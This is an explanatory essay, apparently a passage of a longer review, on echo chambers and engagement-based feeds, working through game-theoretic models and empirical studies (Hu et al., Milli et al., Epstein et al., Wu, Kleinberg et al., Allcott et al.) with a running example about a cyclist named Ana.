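There are two primary sources. A cycling magazine publishes conclusive evidence against the closure if the closure is bad, and a traders' bulletin publishes conclusive evidence for the closure if it is good. Otherwise, each has nothing to report. Readers learn nothing from a cycling magazine's routine enthusiasm for cycling, but criticism of the closure would be news, so the absence of criticism counts in the closure's favour. Hu and colleagues therefore call the magazine biased towards the closure, and call it Ana's "own-biased" source because she favours the closure by default.

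Each player divides a fixed amount of attention, τ, among the primary sources and the other players. The only drawback of following one source is having less attention for the others. A player who gives attention a to a primary source with something to report receives its message with probability 1 − e^(−a). Players who received the message can then pass it on, and a follower who gives one of them attention a hears it with probability 1 − e^(−λa), where λ is the visibility of the player being followed. Finally, all players update their beliefs and decide.

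Take Ana alone, with τ = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Ana's attention | Best decision if she hears nothing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All to the magazine | Support | ½ × 0.5 × e^(−1) = 0.092 |
| Half to each | Support | ½ × 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.152 |
| All to the bulletin | Oppose | ½ × 1 × e^(−1) = 0.184 |

If she plans to support the closure unless she hears otherwise, a message from the bulletin would only tell her to do what she already plans to do. Only the magazine could correct her. When it prints nothing against the closure, her confidence that the closure is good rises from 50% to 73%. A shopkeeper who follows the bulletin and hears nothing becomes 73% sure that the closure is bad.

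In this model, an echo-chamber equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which each player gives attention only to their own-biased source and to other players with the same default. (Perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds to Nash's condition the requirement that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.) Players separate this way even though they are all looking for evidence against their own default, because only players who share that default can pass such evidence on. The shopkeepers follow only the bulletin, so the only news they could give Ana is that the closure is good, which wouldn't change her decision. Another cyclist might have seen the one report that would. She therefore listens to cyclists, and the shopkeepers listen to shopkeepers. When no news arrives, the two groups' beliefs move in opposite directions.

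If the closure is good, 63% of the shopkeepers in this example receive proof of it and change sides, leaving aside what players tell one another. The rest receive no proof and grow surer that the closure is bad. Nobody distrusts anyone, so everyone would believe a message from the other camp. In Nguyen's terms, the camps are therefore epistemic bubbles rather than echo chambers.

Other patterns are possible. If most people follow the bulletin, Ana may do better to join them, because she would then have many informed people to hear from, even though she would have to oppose the closure whenever she heard nothing. Hu and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for two camps of N players each, all with the same β, τ and λ. They assume that players are more visible than the primary sources (λ > 1) and have enough attention to be worth following (τ > log(λ/(λ − 1))). The echo-chamber equilibrium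 is then the only equilibrium if any one of the following goes far enough while the rest stays fixed:

- **Strong preferences.** As β approaches 0, abandoning the default becomes too costly for any information to make up for it.
- **Scarce attention.** As τ falls towards log(λ/(λ − 1)), other players become hardly more useful than the primary source itself.
- **A large population.** As N grows, each extra person to follow adds less and less.

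The preference needed to keep the camps separate is weaker when the camps are larger. With λ = 2, τ = 2 and two players in each camp, following one informed peer multiplies the chance of missing a message by 0.855. If Ana defected to the shopkeepers, she would have two such peers instead of one, which would cut that chance by a further 14.5%. She stays if sticking to her default reduces the loss from an error by at least 14.5%, which means β ≤ 0.855. With three players in each camp the limit rises to 0.922, and in very large camps almost any leaning is enough. Above these limits the equilibrium can fail. With two players in each camp, both camps follow the same source when β is at least 0.864, and there is no equilibrium without randomisation when β is between 0.855 and 0.864. With three in each camp, separate chambers and a single shared source are both equilibria when β is between 0.893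 and 0.922.

A platform with millions of users seems to meet the population condition easily, but forcing it to show both sides wouldn't necessarily help. Hu and colleagues replace the two sources with one that reports on either state. Ana still needs only news against the closure, but now anyone, including shopkeepers, might have it. People then divide their attention as they would in a chamber twice the size, relying more on one another and reading less of the source themselves. In a large society, this makes everyone's decisions worse on average.

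The chambers can weaken when waiting for news is costly. A person who already leans towards the closure may then read the bulletin first, because it is more likely to publish something conclusive and let them stop. In one numerical example, a lone reader does this when the waiting cost is between 0.064 and 0.111. With a second player to learn from, reading the bulletin first is an equilibrium strategy only between 0.106 and 0.111, about a tenth of the original range.

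This theory is more about sorting than comfort. Its readers choose the magazine that leans their way to catch the rare report that would change their minds, and a feed that hid such reports would be worthless to them. The model also predicts that most people in an echo chamber become more certain of their views, while a minority reverse them completely. According to Hu and colleagues, social media studies have often looked for one of these effects but rarely for both together, so this distinctive prediction remains largely untested.

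### What people choose and what they say they want

Researchers have documented selective exposure, the tendency to choose congenial information and avoid the rest, for decades. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) cites Natalie Stroud's work from 2008 and a 2024 study of online news in Europe and the United States by Mangold, Schoch and Stier. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) cites a study in *Nature* which found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google Search had shown them. Search results can't explain that difference, so some of the sorting must come from the users.

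More Americans say they prefer chronological feeds than algorithmic ones, by 46% to 26% in YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, however, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that keen users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It is just as possible that people who like algorithmic feeds use social media more, or that both reflect age, since Sky TG24 also reports a strong link to age. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays, compared with 16% of older adults. The figure for under-30s had been 38% in March 2023.

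People who prefer one order don't necessarily reject the other. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, an earlier survey, asked about each separately, and 76% rated chronological display as good, while 48% said the same of algorithmic display. A preference about order also doesn't show which opinions people want to see. Ana's chronological feed, which contains only her cycling club, would be more agreeable than most ranked ones. The poll matters mainly because the heaviest users are also the ones who most like what they get, and they supply a disproportionate share of the viewing time that platforms sell.

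*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares what American social media users aged 18 to 24 say they want in a feed with how they behave. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with unreliable ones.

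Kim and colleagues counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they later gave one coin or none. They excluded only four people for showing no gap, but a gap was easy to show, because anyone who spreads ten coins evenly over eight posts gives most of them just one. All 20 people in the final sample had a gap, so the study is more useful for describing such gaps than for estimating how common they are. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of them.

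In interviews, the 20 participants arranged a feed for one of three invented users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random orderings were. Participants favoured trustworthy sources and mixed left and right posts about as much as the engagement ranking did, although nothing required them to include opposing views. This is weak evidence against the first premise, because Kim and colleagues deliberately included both sides in the pool of 15 posts, and people may choose a more balanced feed for an imaginary stranger than for themselves.

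The gap also concerns reliability more than agreement. It doesn't contradict the premise, which is about what people pick and stay with, but it does affect what the payoffs in the feed game mean. If Ana's payoff of 5 for accepting an Agreeable feed is based only on what she does in a spare minute, she might rate that feed lower on reflection.

### Exposure, attention and trust

Sceptics argue that people encounter far more disagreement online than talk of bubbles implies. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Twitter by Pablo Barberá, which found that political discussion was segregated by ideology but that most users saw opposing content through weak ties, such as former classmates and colleagues' friends. Andrew Guess's work, also cited in *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, found that Americans' online media diets were mostly moderate. There is also little evidence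 of the feared consequences. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined two large panel surveys, one from the 2020 election and one from the pandemic, with records of online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that feeds seal people off, but less against the first premise, which requires only that people favour agreeable content when they have the choice. Ana can see a shopkeeper's post every day, scroll past it and spend her half-hour on posts about cycle lanes. Measures of which outlets people use may miss this kind of selection. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* points out that two groups can read the same newspaper but choose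 different articles.

People who do read an opposing article may read it differently from one they agree with. *Evaluating Eye Tracking and Electroencephalography as Indicator for Selective Exposure* (2025) recorded eye movements and brain activity while people read online news, and found a significant difference in one brain rhythm, theta-band synchronisation, between articles that matched their attitudes and articles that didn't. This suggests that readers process the two kinds differently, but it can't show which they believe. Reading an article also doesn't mean trusting it, as Nguyen's echo chambers show.

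The distinction between exposure and attention can be pushed too far. If every encounter with an opponent counts as mere exposure, no amount of disagreement in a feed could count against the premise that users choose agreeable content. And exposure does sometimes change people. Hu and colleagues cite a study of Brazil's 2016 impeachment debate, which found that Twitter users who met opposing content through their inner circle held less uniform beliefs within their ideological groups. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* cites a field experiment which found that Fox News viewers who consumed news from the other side learned from it and moderated their attitudes. But researchers arranged for them to consume that news, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have chosen it themselves.

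## What engagement-based ranking actually serves

For the comfortable outcome to last, a platform must also earn more from agreeable content than from anything else it could show the same users. In the feed game, an Agreeable feed earned the platform 6 from accepting users, while a Mixed feed of well-made opposing posts earned 4. Real platforms can also show people posts that annoy them, which may hold attention better than either feed.

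### The case for agreeable feeds

Much of what people see on Facebook comes from sources that share their politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed the feeds of active adult US users in summer 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was explicitly political.

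The same researchers then ran an experiment on 23,377 users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Facebook demoted all content from like-minded sources for about half of them, which cut its share of what they saw to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. These users were more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to react to each opposing one. This would be good evidence for the second premise if reactions were the same as revenue.

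Time spent on Facebook, however, hardly changed. The estimated fall of 0.02 standard deviations was too small to distinguish from zero. People did view fewer posts on a typical day, 255 instead of 267, so a platform that shows one advertisement for every ten posts would show about 4% fewer advertisements. Politically neutral sources also replaced more of the demoted posts than opposing sources did. The experiment therefore shows the effects of a feed with less agreement, but provides little evidence about a feed full of opponents.

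Some theoretical work supports the premise more strongly. In *Feed for good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024), a model platform that maximises engagement exploits the similarities between users so heavily that it locks them in echo chambers. *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (Hu, Li and Segal, 2020) finds that a news aggregator that maximises attention gives skewed information to voters with extreme views. Whether real feeds look like this depends on what real users react to.

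### What Twitter's ranking added

Isolating the effect of ranking requires comparing a person's ranked feed with what they would have seen without ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was attacking political opponents.

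The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
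| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranked timeline gave readers slightly more of what they wanted overall, but they said they would rather not see the political tweets it selected, which they liked less than those in the chronological timeline. The company's own experiments had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

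In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues (2023) gave the shares behind some of these averages. In the ranked timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% attacked the author's opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological one. Ranking also increased the share of political tweets from the reader's own side, from 48% to 50%, and from the other side, from 11% to 16%. So users' choices of whom to follow had already tilted their political feeds toward their own side, and ranking then raised the other side's share more than their own side's.

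Milli and colleagues also tested ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, then kept the ten highest out of roughly twenty. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked timeline.

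This is a problem for the second premise. The more comfortable feed was the one people chose deliberately, and the platform had moved away from it in pursuit of engagement. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and the software had picked half of those for engagement. People might have chosen civil posts from the other side if more had been available. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the new ranking no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side.

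### Values, replies and the partisan gap

A later study of X supports the same conclusion. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and asked about their personal values, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and personal security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers worked out which of those posts were more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

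The study used a rank correlation to measure how well the values in a feed matched the user's own. The correlation is 1 if both rank the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if there is no relation. Posts in the "Following" feed matched users' values moderately well (0.30). The values that the algorithm amplified did not (−0.15), and the gap differed by party.

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
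|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the correlation for amplification was −0.20 among Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, among Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause much of the mismatch. People like and repost what fits their values, but they often reply in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions, yet X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts about tradition would therefore see more of them and have more to argue with. Republicans may escape this loop because the most popular posts on X tend to express values closer to theirs.

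There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the mismatch. The data on individual reactions came from 149 participants and 961 events, which would include only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. The mismatch is also small, and it concerns values rather than opinions. Across the sample, the algorithm favoured posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society over posts about caring and nature. If Ana cares most about nature, she could count as mismatched even if nobody in her feed disagreed with her about cycling. A ranking that promoted the same values to everyone could produce much of the partisan gap without learning what annoys each user.

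Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke angry reactions), according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

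Experiments by marketing researchers Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz give the reply mechanism some independent support. They showed more than 500,000 Americans political posts about gun control, Obamacare and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Study* (2024). People interacted more with posts that challenged their views than with those that agreed with them. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* attributes this "confrontation effect" largely to outrage. *New article in OBHDP (October 23rd, 2024)* contrasts this effect with the usual finding that people avoid information that contradicts them.

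The two findings are compatible, because choosing a source is different from reacting to a post. Ana would never sign up for a newsletter from the drivers' lobby, but if its post appears in her feed she may write three replies. This also explains why Epstein and colleagues found that the accounts people follow match their values well, while the posts the software promotes from those accounts match them poorly. Asking people what they value could correct the mismatch. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-rank feeds by users' own values in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, but Epstein warned, according to Stanford HAI, that doing so could leave people with little more than echoes of their tastes.

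### Does provocation pay?

Replies are valuable to advertisers only if they keep people on the platform. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether toxic content does this. As ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that tracked their activity. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts (rude, disrespectful or hostile ones) from a randomly chosen group of these users. That group spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and wrote posts that were less toxic. They also moved some of their time to social media that the extension didn't filter.

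*Toxic content and user engagement on social media* reports a survey experiment that suggests toxicity arouses curiosity, and that what engages people is not necessarily good for them. This is the most direct evidence that an unpleasant feed can earn more than a pleasant one. It doesn't show that users prefer opponents' insults to agreement, because the posts hidden in the study could also include attacks by people on their own side. Measures of engagement also don't all respond in the same way. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which demoting partisan hostility on Twitter left liking and sharing unchanged.

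The feed game can accommodate this evidence with a third row, a Provocative feed that is mostly agreeable but includes hostile posts. Suppose that if users accept this feed, they get 4 and the platform gets 6.5, and if they seek other views, they get 3 and the platform gets 4.

| | Users accept | Users seek other views |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeable feed** | 5, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **Provocative feed** | 4, 6.5 | 3, 4 |
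| **Mixed feed** | 3, 4 | 7, 7 |

The comfortable outcome is no longer an equilibrium, because a platform with accepting users gains 0.5 by adding provocation. The new outcome is an equilibrium. Users like this feed less than the Agreeable one, but they put up with it because their payoff would fall from 4 to 3 if they started seeking on their own, and the platform has no reason to go back. On these numbers, platforms and users can get stuck, as the claim says, but with a provocative feed rather than a comfortable one.

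A publisher that relies on subscriptions may lose money on the same articles that profit a site funded by advertising. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) followed the registered readers of a large European newspaper for 40 weeks. When the paper published more polarising articles for reasons unrelated to reader demand, people spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. During a national election, reading such articles made people less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel. Yan and Miller estimate that the lost subscriptions cost at least 59 times as much as the extra advertising earned. The direction of this effect matters, but the ratio should not be applied to every reader, because it rests on an estimated fall of 1.6 percentage points in a weekly subscription rate that averages only 0.63%, and an average rate can't fall below zero.

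### When challenging readers earns more clicks

A platform might show people opposing material for reasons other than outrage. Wu (2022), in *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news*, models a news aggregator designed only to maximize clicks and a rational reader who cares only about making the right decision. The aggregator has information about what the reader believes but not about what is true. It shows one headline, and the reader decides whether opening the article is worth the time.

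Wu's leading example can be applied to Ana's city. Half of all outlets favour closing the centre to cars, and half oppose it. If the closure is good, outlets that favour it always praise it. If an outlet's position is wrong, it still argues for that position three times out of four, and admits the truth the rest of the time. Ana is 80% sure that the closure is good, and has to support or oppose it. She can see whether a headline praises or criticises the closure, but learns which kind of outlet wrote it only when she opens the article.

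| Headline | Outlet she finds | Chance | Her belief that the closure is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises | In favour | 84% | 76% | Support |
| Praises | Against | 16% | 100% | Support |
| Criticises | Against | 96% | 83% | Support |
| Criticises | In favour | 4% | 0% | Oppose |

If Ana reads nothing, she supports the closure and has an 80% chance of being right. Opening the favourable article doesn't improve her chances, because she would support the closure whatever she found. Opening the critical article raises them to 84%, because there is a 4% chance that a normally friendly outlet has admitted the closure is bad. If the article turns out to be from an outlet that is always critical, she becomes slightly more confident in the closure, because she has ruled out the more damaging possibility that the criticism came from a friendly outlet.

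Let U₀ be her expected payoff without reading, U the payoff after opening a given article, and c the cost of her time. She clicks when

U − U₀ ≥ c

The left side is 0.04 for the critical headline and 0 for the favourable one. If the value of her reading time is above 0 but no more than 0.04, she opens only the critical article, so an aggregator that wants clicks shows her that headline. She gains less from reading it the more certain she already is. If she were 95% sure, the critical article would raise her chance of being right by only one percentage point, and she might not open either article.

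Wu proves the result for a much wider range of news, under two main conditions. First, the most persuasive articles behind a favourable headline must support the closure more strongly than the weakest articles behind a critical one, and the same must hold in reverse. Otherwise, headlines would be a poor guide to which articles could change a reader's mind. Second, if either headline could lead a reader to either decision, she must find one headline more useful than the other, unless she is exactly torn between the two decisions. Under these conditions, personalisation helps people with minority views. Without it, the aggregator would pick headlines to challenge the majority, and the minority would see mostly what they already believed.

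A strong taste for agreement reverses the answer. Suppose the effort of reading lowers Ana's payoff by 0.02, the pleasure of agreement raises it by 0.03, and the displeasure of criticism lowers it by 0.03. The favourable article is then worth 0.01 to her and the critical one −0.01, so the aggregator panders. Wu shows that the original result holds when confirmation bias is moderate but not when it is large.

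The answer also changes when people choose sources instead of headlines. If Ana had to subscribe to one outlet before seeing any of its articles, an outlet in favour of the closure would give her an 85% chance of being right, while an outlet against it would leave her at 80%, so she would subscribe to the one that shares her view. Wu doesn't apply the model to social media, partly because people there follow accounts and partly because those who post have motives of their own.

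Wu cites a 2016 study of web browsing by Flaxman, Goel and Rao that fits this distinction. About 18% of the political news that people reached through an aggregator came from the opposing side, compared with about 2.5% when they went directly to news sites. The model therefore shows that maximising clicks doesn't by itself lead to comfort. But the readers in the model click to learn, and people who reply to insults on X probably have other reasons.

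### Which posts count as comfortable

Much of the disagreement about the second premise comes from grouping very different posts together. Four kinds could appear in Ana's feed.

| Post | Fits her views? | Pleasant? | Asks her to reconsider? | Comfortable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend praises the new cycle lane | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A campaigner on her side mocks drivers | Yes | Often | No | Usually |
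| A shopkeeper calmly explains lost deliveries | No | Seldom | Yes | No |
| A driver calls cyclists a menace | No | No | No | No |

The campaigner's post is hostile, but it is comfortable if Ana enjoys it, because it fits what she believes and requires nothing of her. Many people seem to want such posts. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference, attacks on the reader's own side became less common, but attacks on the other side did not. Hostility in a feed is therefore not necessarily evidence that the feed is uncomfortable.

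Showing the shopkeeper's post may not be bad for business, even though a comfortable feed has to exclude it above all others. The economist Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets chosen at random. People visited the sites of the outlets they were offered, even when these did not match their politics. Yan and Miller similarly found that when the newspaper published more articles on economics, globalisation and the environment from the side readers usually neglected, readers read more of those articles.

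The driver's insult is the hardest case for the claim that feeds are comfortable. Defenders of the claim can reply that the insult confirms Ana's identity by showing her that drivers are as unreasonable as she thought and making her feel closer to other cyclists. Some research supports this. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* cites research in which negative emotions after terrorist attacks and during the pandemic strengthened people's identification with their own group, and proposes that online hostility may make users' posts more ideologically uniform. *Debunking in a world of tribes* found that Facebook users who commented on posts debunking conspiracy theories were more likely to stay active on conspiracy pages than those who didn't, but these commenters may have been more committed from the start.

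The reply becomes untestable if every possible feed counts as comfortable. Praise would be comfortable because it pleases Ana, insults because they confirm her identity, and the shopkeeper's argument, if she reads it to the end, because it lets her feel open-minded. No feed could then contradict the claim. A testable version would predict how hostile posts affect users. For example, it might predict that such posts bring users closer to their own side, leave their opinions unchanged and make them want more hostile posts.

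Existing studies test these predictions only indirectly, because they examine whole feeds rather than insults alone. Milli and colleagues found that the ranked timeline improved readers' opinion of their own side by 0.08 standard deviations, but had no significant effect among left-leaning users. People also wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users to stay on either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithmic feed therefore didn't simply protect existing opinions, although part of the shift, on the criminal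 investigations into Donald Trump, seems to have come mostly from his more loyal supporters.

It is clearer to keep the original definition, which requires comfortable content to fit both what users like and what they believe. By that definition, the driver's insult isn't comfortable, and a platform that earns more by showing it is evidence against the second premise. It is easier to defend a weaker premise, that platforms earn most from feeds that seldom make people reconsider. Profitable insults are as consistent with this premise as profitable praise, but if the shopkeeper's post proved profitable, that would count against it.

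### Replies, likes and viewing time

The most profitable kind of post also depends on what a platform measures. Suppose Ana will probably like a photograph of a cycle lane but look at it for only five seconds. She will read the driver's insult for ten seconds and probably reply. She will watch the shopkeeper's video about deliveries for forty seconds without reacting. A ranking based on likes puts the photograph first, one based on replies puts the insult first, and one based on viewing time puts the video first.

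Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) measured part of this difference in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*. They built an imitation social network and filled it with posts by politicians, half from the left and half from the right. Participants in one British and three American studies had two minutes to scroll through the posts, which were cut off after about 100 characters. They could click "Read more", like a post or share it. If one participant was a standard deviation further to the right than another, their odds of liking or sharing a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one were almost twice as high. The equivalent odds for clicking "Read more" were only about 8% higher.

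People therefore read much more widely than their likes suggest. A platform that learns from likes and shares would show Ana cyclists' posts and little else, while one that learns from what she reads would have much less reason to exclude the shopkeepers. But opening a post doesn't mean spending time on it. Barrie and colleagues also point out that political cues may be more obvious on real platforms, where names and pictures help people avoid the other side.

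Ranking by viewing time doesn't necessarily favour calm posts either. In the experiment that hid toxic content, which included YouTube, people spent less time on the platforms when that content was hidden. Platforms also combine several measures. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's software predicted likes and comments as well as how long people would watch. Such a formula can give a comfortable feed to someone who mostly likes posts and an irritating one to someone who argues in the comments.

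## Why short-term incentives hold both sides in place

A platform can count likes, replies and viewing time within days. The benefits of a more demanding feed would probably take months to appear for both the company and its users. According to the third premise, this delay helps keep everyone in the comfortable outcome.

Suppose that reading a shopkeeper's long post tonight takes effort that Ana counts as 2 and gives her understanding that she counts as 3 over the next few weeks. She would gain by reading it. But if she gives anything that comes later half weight, a tendency economists call present bias, the post is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to her tonight, so she scrolls past it. When she plans on Sunday for Monday evening, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so reading is worth half of 3 − 2, or +0.5. She plans to read the post on Monday, but when Monday comes she scrolls past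 it again.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a conflict of this kind into a model of a feed. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, whose judgement counts as the user's real preference. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
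- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- q is the span of the content, the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- p is its "moreishness", the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. The expected number of items T and the expected net value S are therefore

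T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows roughly what a visit is worth, and doesn't open the app at all if S is negative.

If Ana has v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she wants about ten items in an evening. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to Ana |
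|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, engagement almost doubles and Ana loses nine-tenths of the benefit. At 0.92 a visit would be worth −1.5 to her, so she abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value reaches zero, which for Ana is at 20 items.

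The company could easily misread the third row. If it had improved its content so that q rose from 0.9 to about 0.93, Ana would also have viewed 14 items, but the visit would have been worth 14 to her instead of 6. The company can't distinguish the two cases by the length of her visits. The model's platform wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people who stay longer enjoy themselves more.

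Engagement and welfare can also diverge without moreishness. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. If Ana wants to fix a slipping bicycle chain, one clear video would be enough, but a string of vague ones keeps her searching. If q rises to 0.95 and v falls to 1.2, with no moreishness, she views 20 items instead of 10 and the visit is worth 4 instead of 10.

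Moreishness is not always bad, since the posts that are hardest to put down may also be better. If v rose with p, so that v = 2 + p, Ana would benefit from more moreish content until p reached 0.68, after which she would start to lose.

Improvements can look like failures for the same reason. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten in the p = 0.9 feed with a reminder to take a break, which hooks nobody and has no value in itself. This lowers p to 0.81 and v to 1.8. Ana's visit shrinks from 19 items to about 14, but its value to her rises from 1 to 3.7. A company that watches only engagement would see it fall by about a quarter and remove the reminders.

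The model doesn't identify which posts leave people wanting more. Either a photograph of a cycle lane or an insult might keep Ana scrolling, so the model explains why she could stay in a feed longer than she wants, whether or not the feed is comfortable.

### Habit and self-control

The main evidence that people behave like this comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). The paper treats addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases use tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people intend to cut down and then don't. Habit alone needn't harm anyone, but it compounds any overuse that a lack of self-control produces.

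In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants' use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, during the payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) restate these results in a policy brief with the same title as the original paper, *Digital addiction*.

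To test self-control, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89% used the feature, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. Someone without a self-control problem would have no reason to pay for limits on their own use. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimate that self-control problems, together with the habits they reinforce, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

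The effect varied widely around that average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said beforehand that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The participants had also volunteered and had help setting limits, so the limits probably worked better than a menu option would. But short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so current feeds may be harder to put down.

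Using social media less made people only slightly better off. The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the smaller rise among those who set limits was not statistically significant. Later work by the same researchers found an improvement of about 0.05 when people gave up Facebook or Instagram for five weeks. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States. But they also cite estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to their users, so people can overuse a platform and still value having it.

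The 2022 paper adds that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their lack of self-control. This makes them more naive than the users in Kleinberg's model, who stay away as soon as visits stop being worthwhile. If Ana believed p was 0.8 when it was really 0.92, she would expect a visit to be worth 6 but get −1.5, and she would keep coming back.

All of this evidence concerns how long people scroll, and none of it measures whether the minutes they regretted went to agreeable posts or would otherwise have gone to opposing views. Allcott and colleagues therefore give good evidence that immediate temptation outweighs users' own plans, but only indirect evidence that it keeps them from more demanding content.

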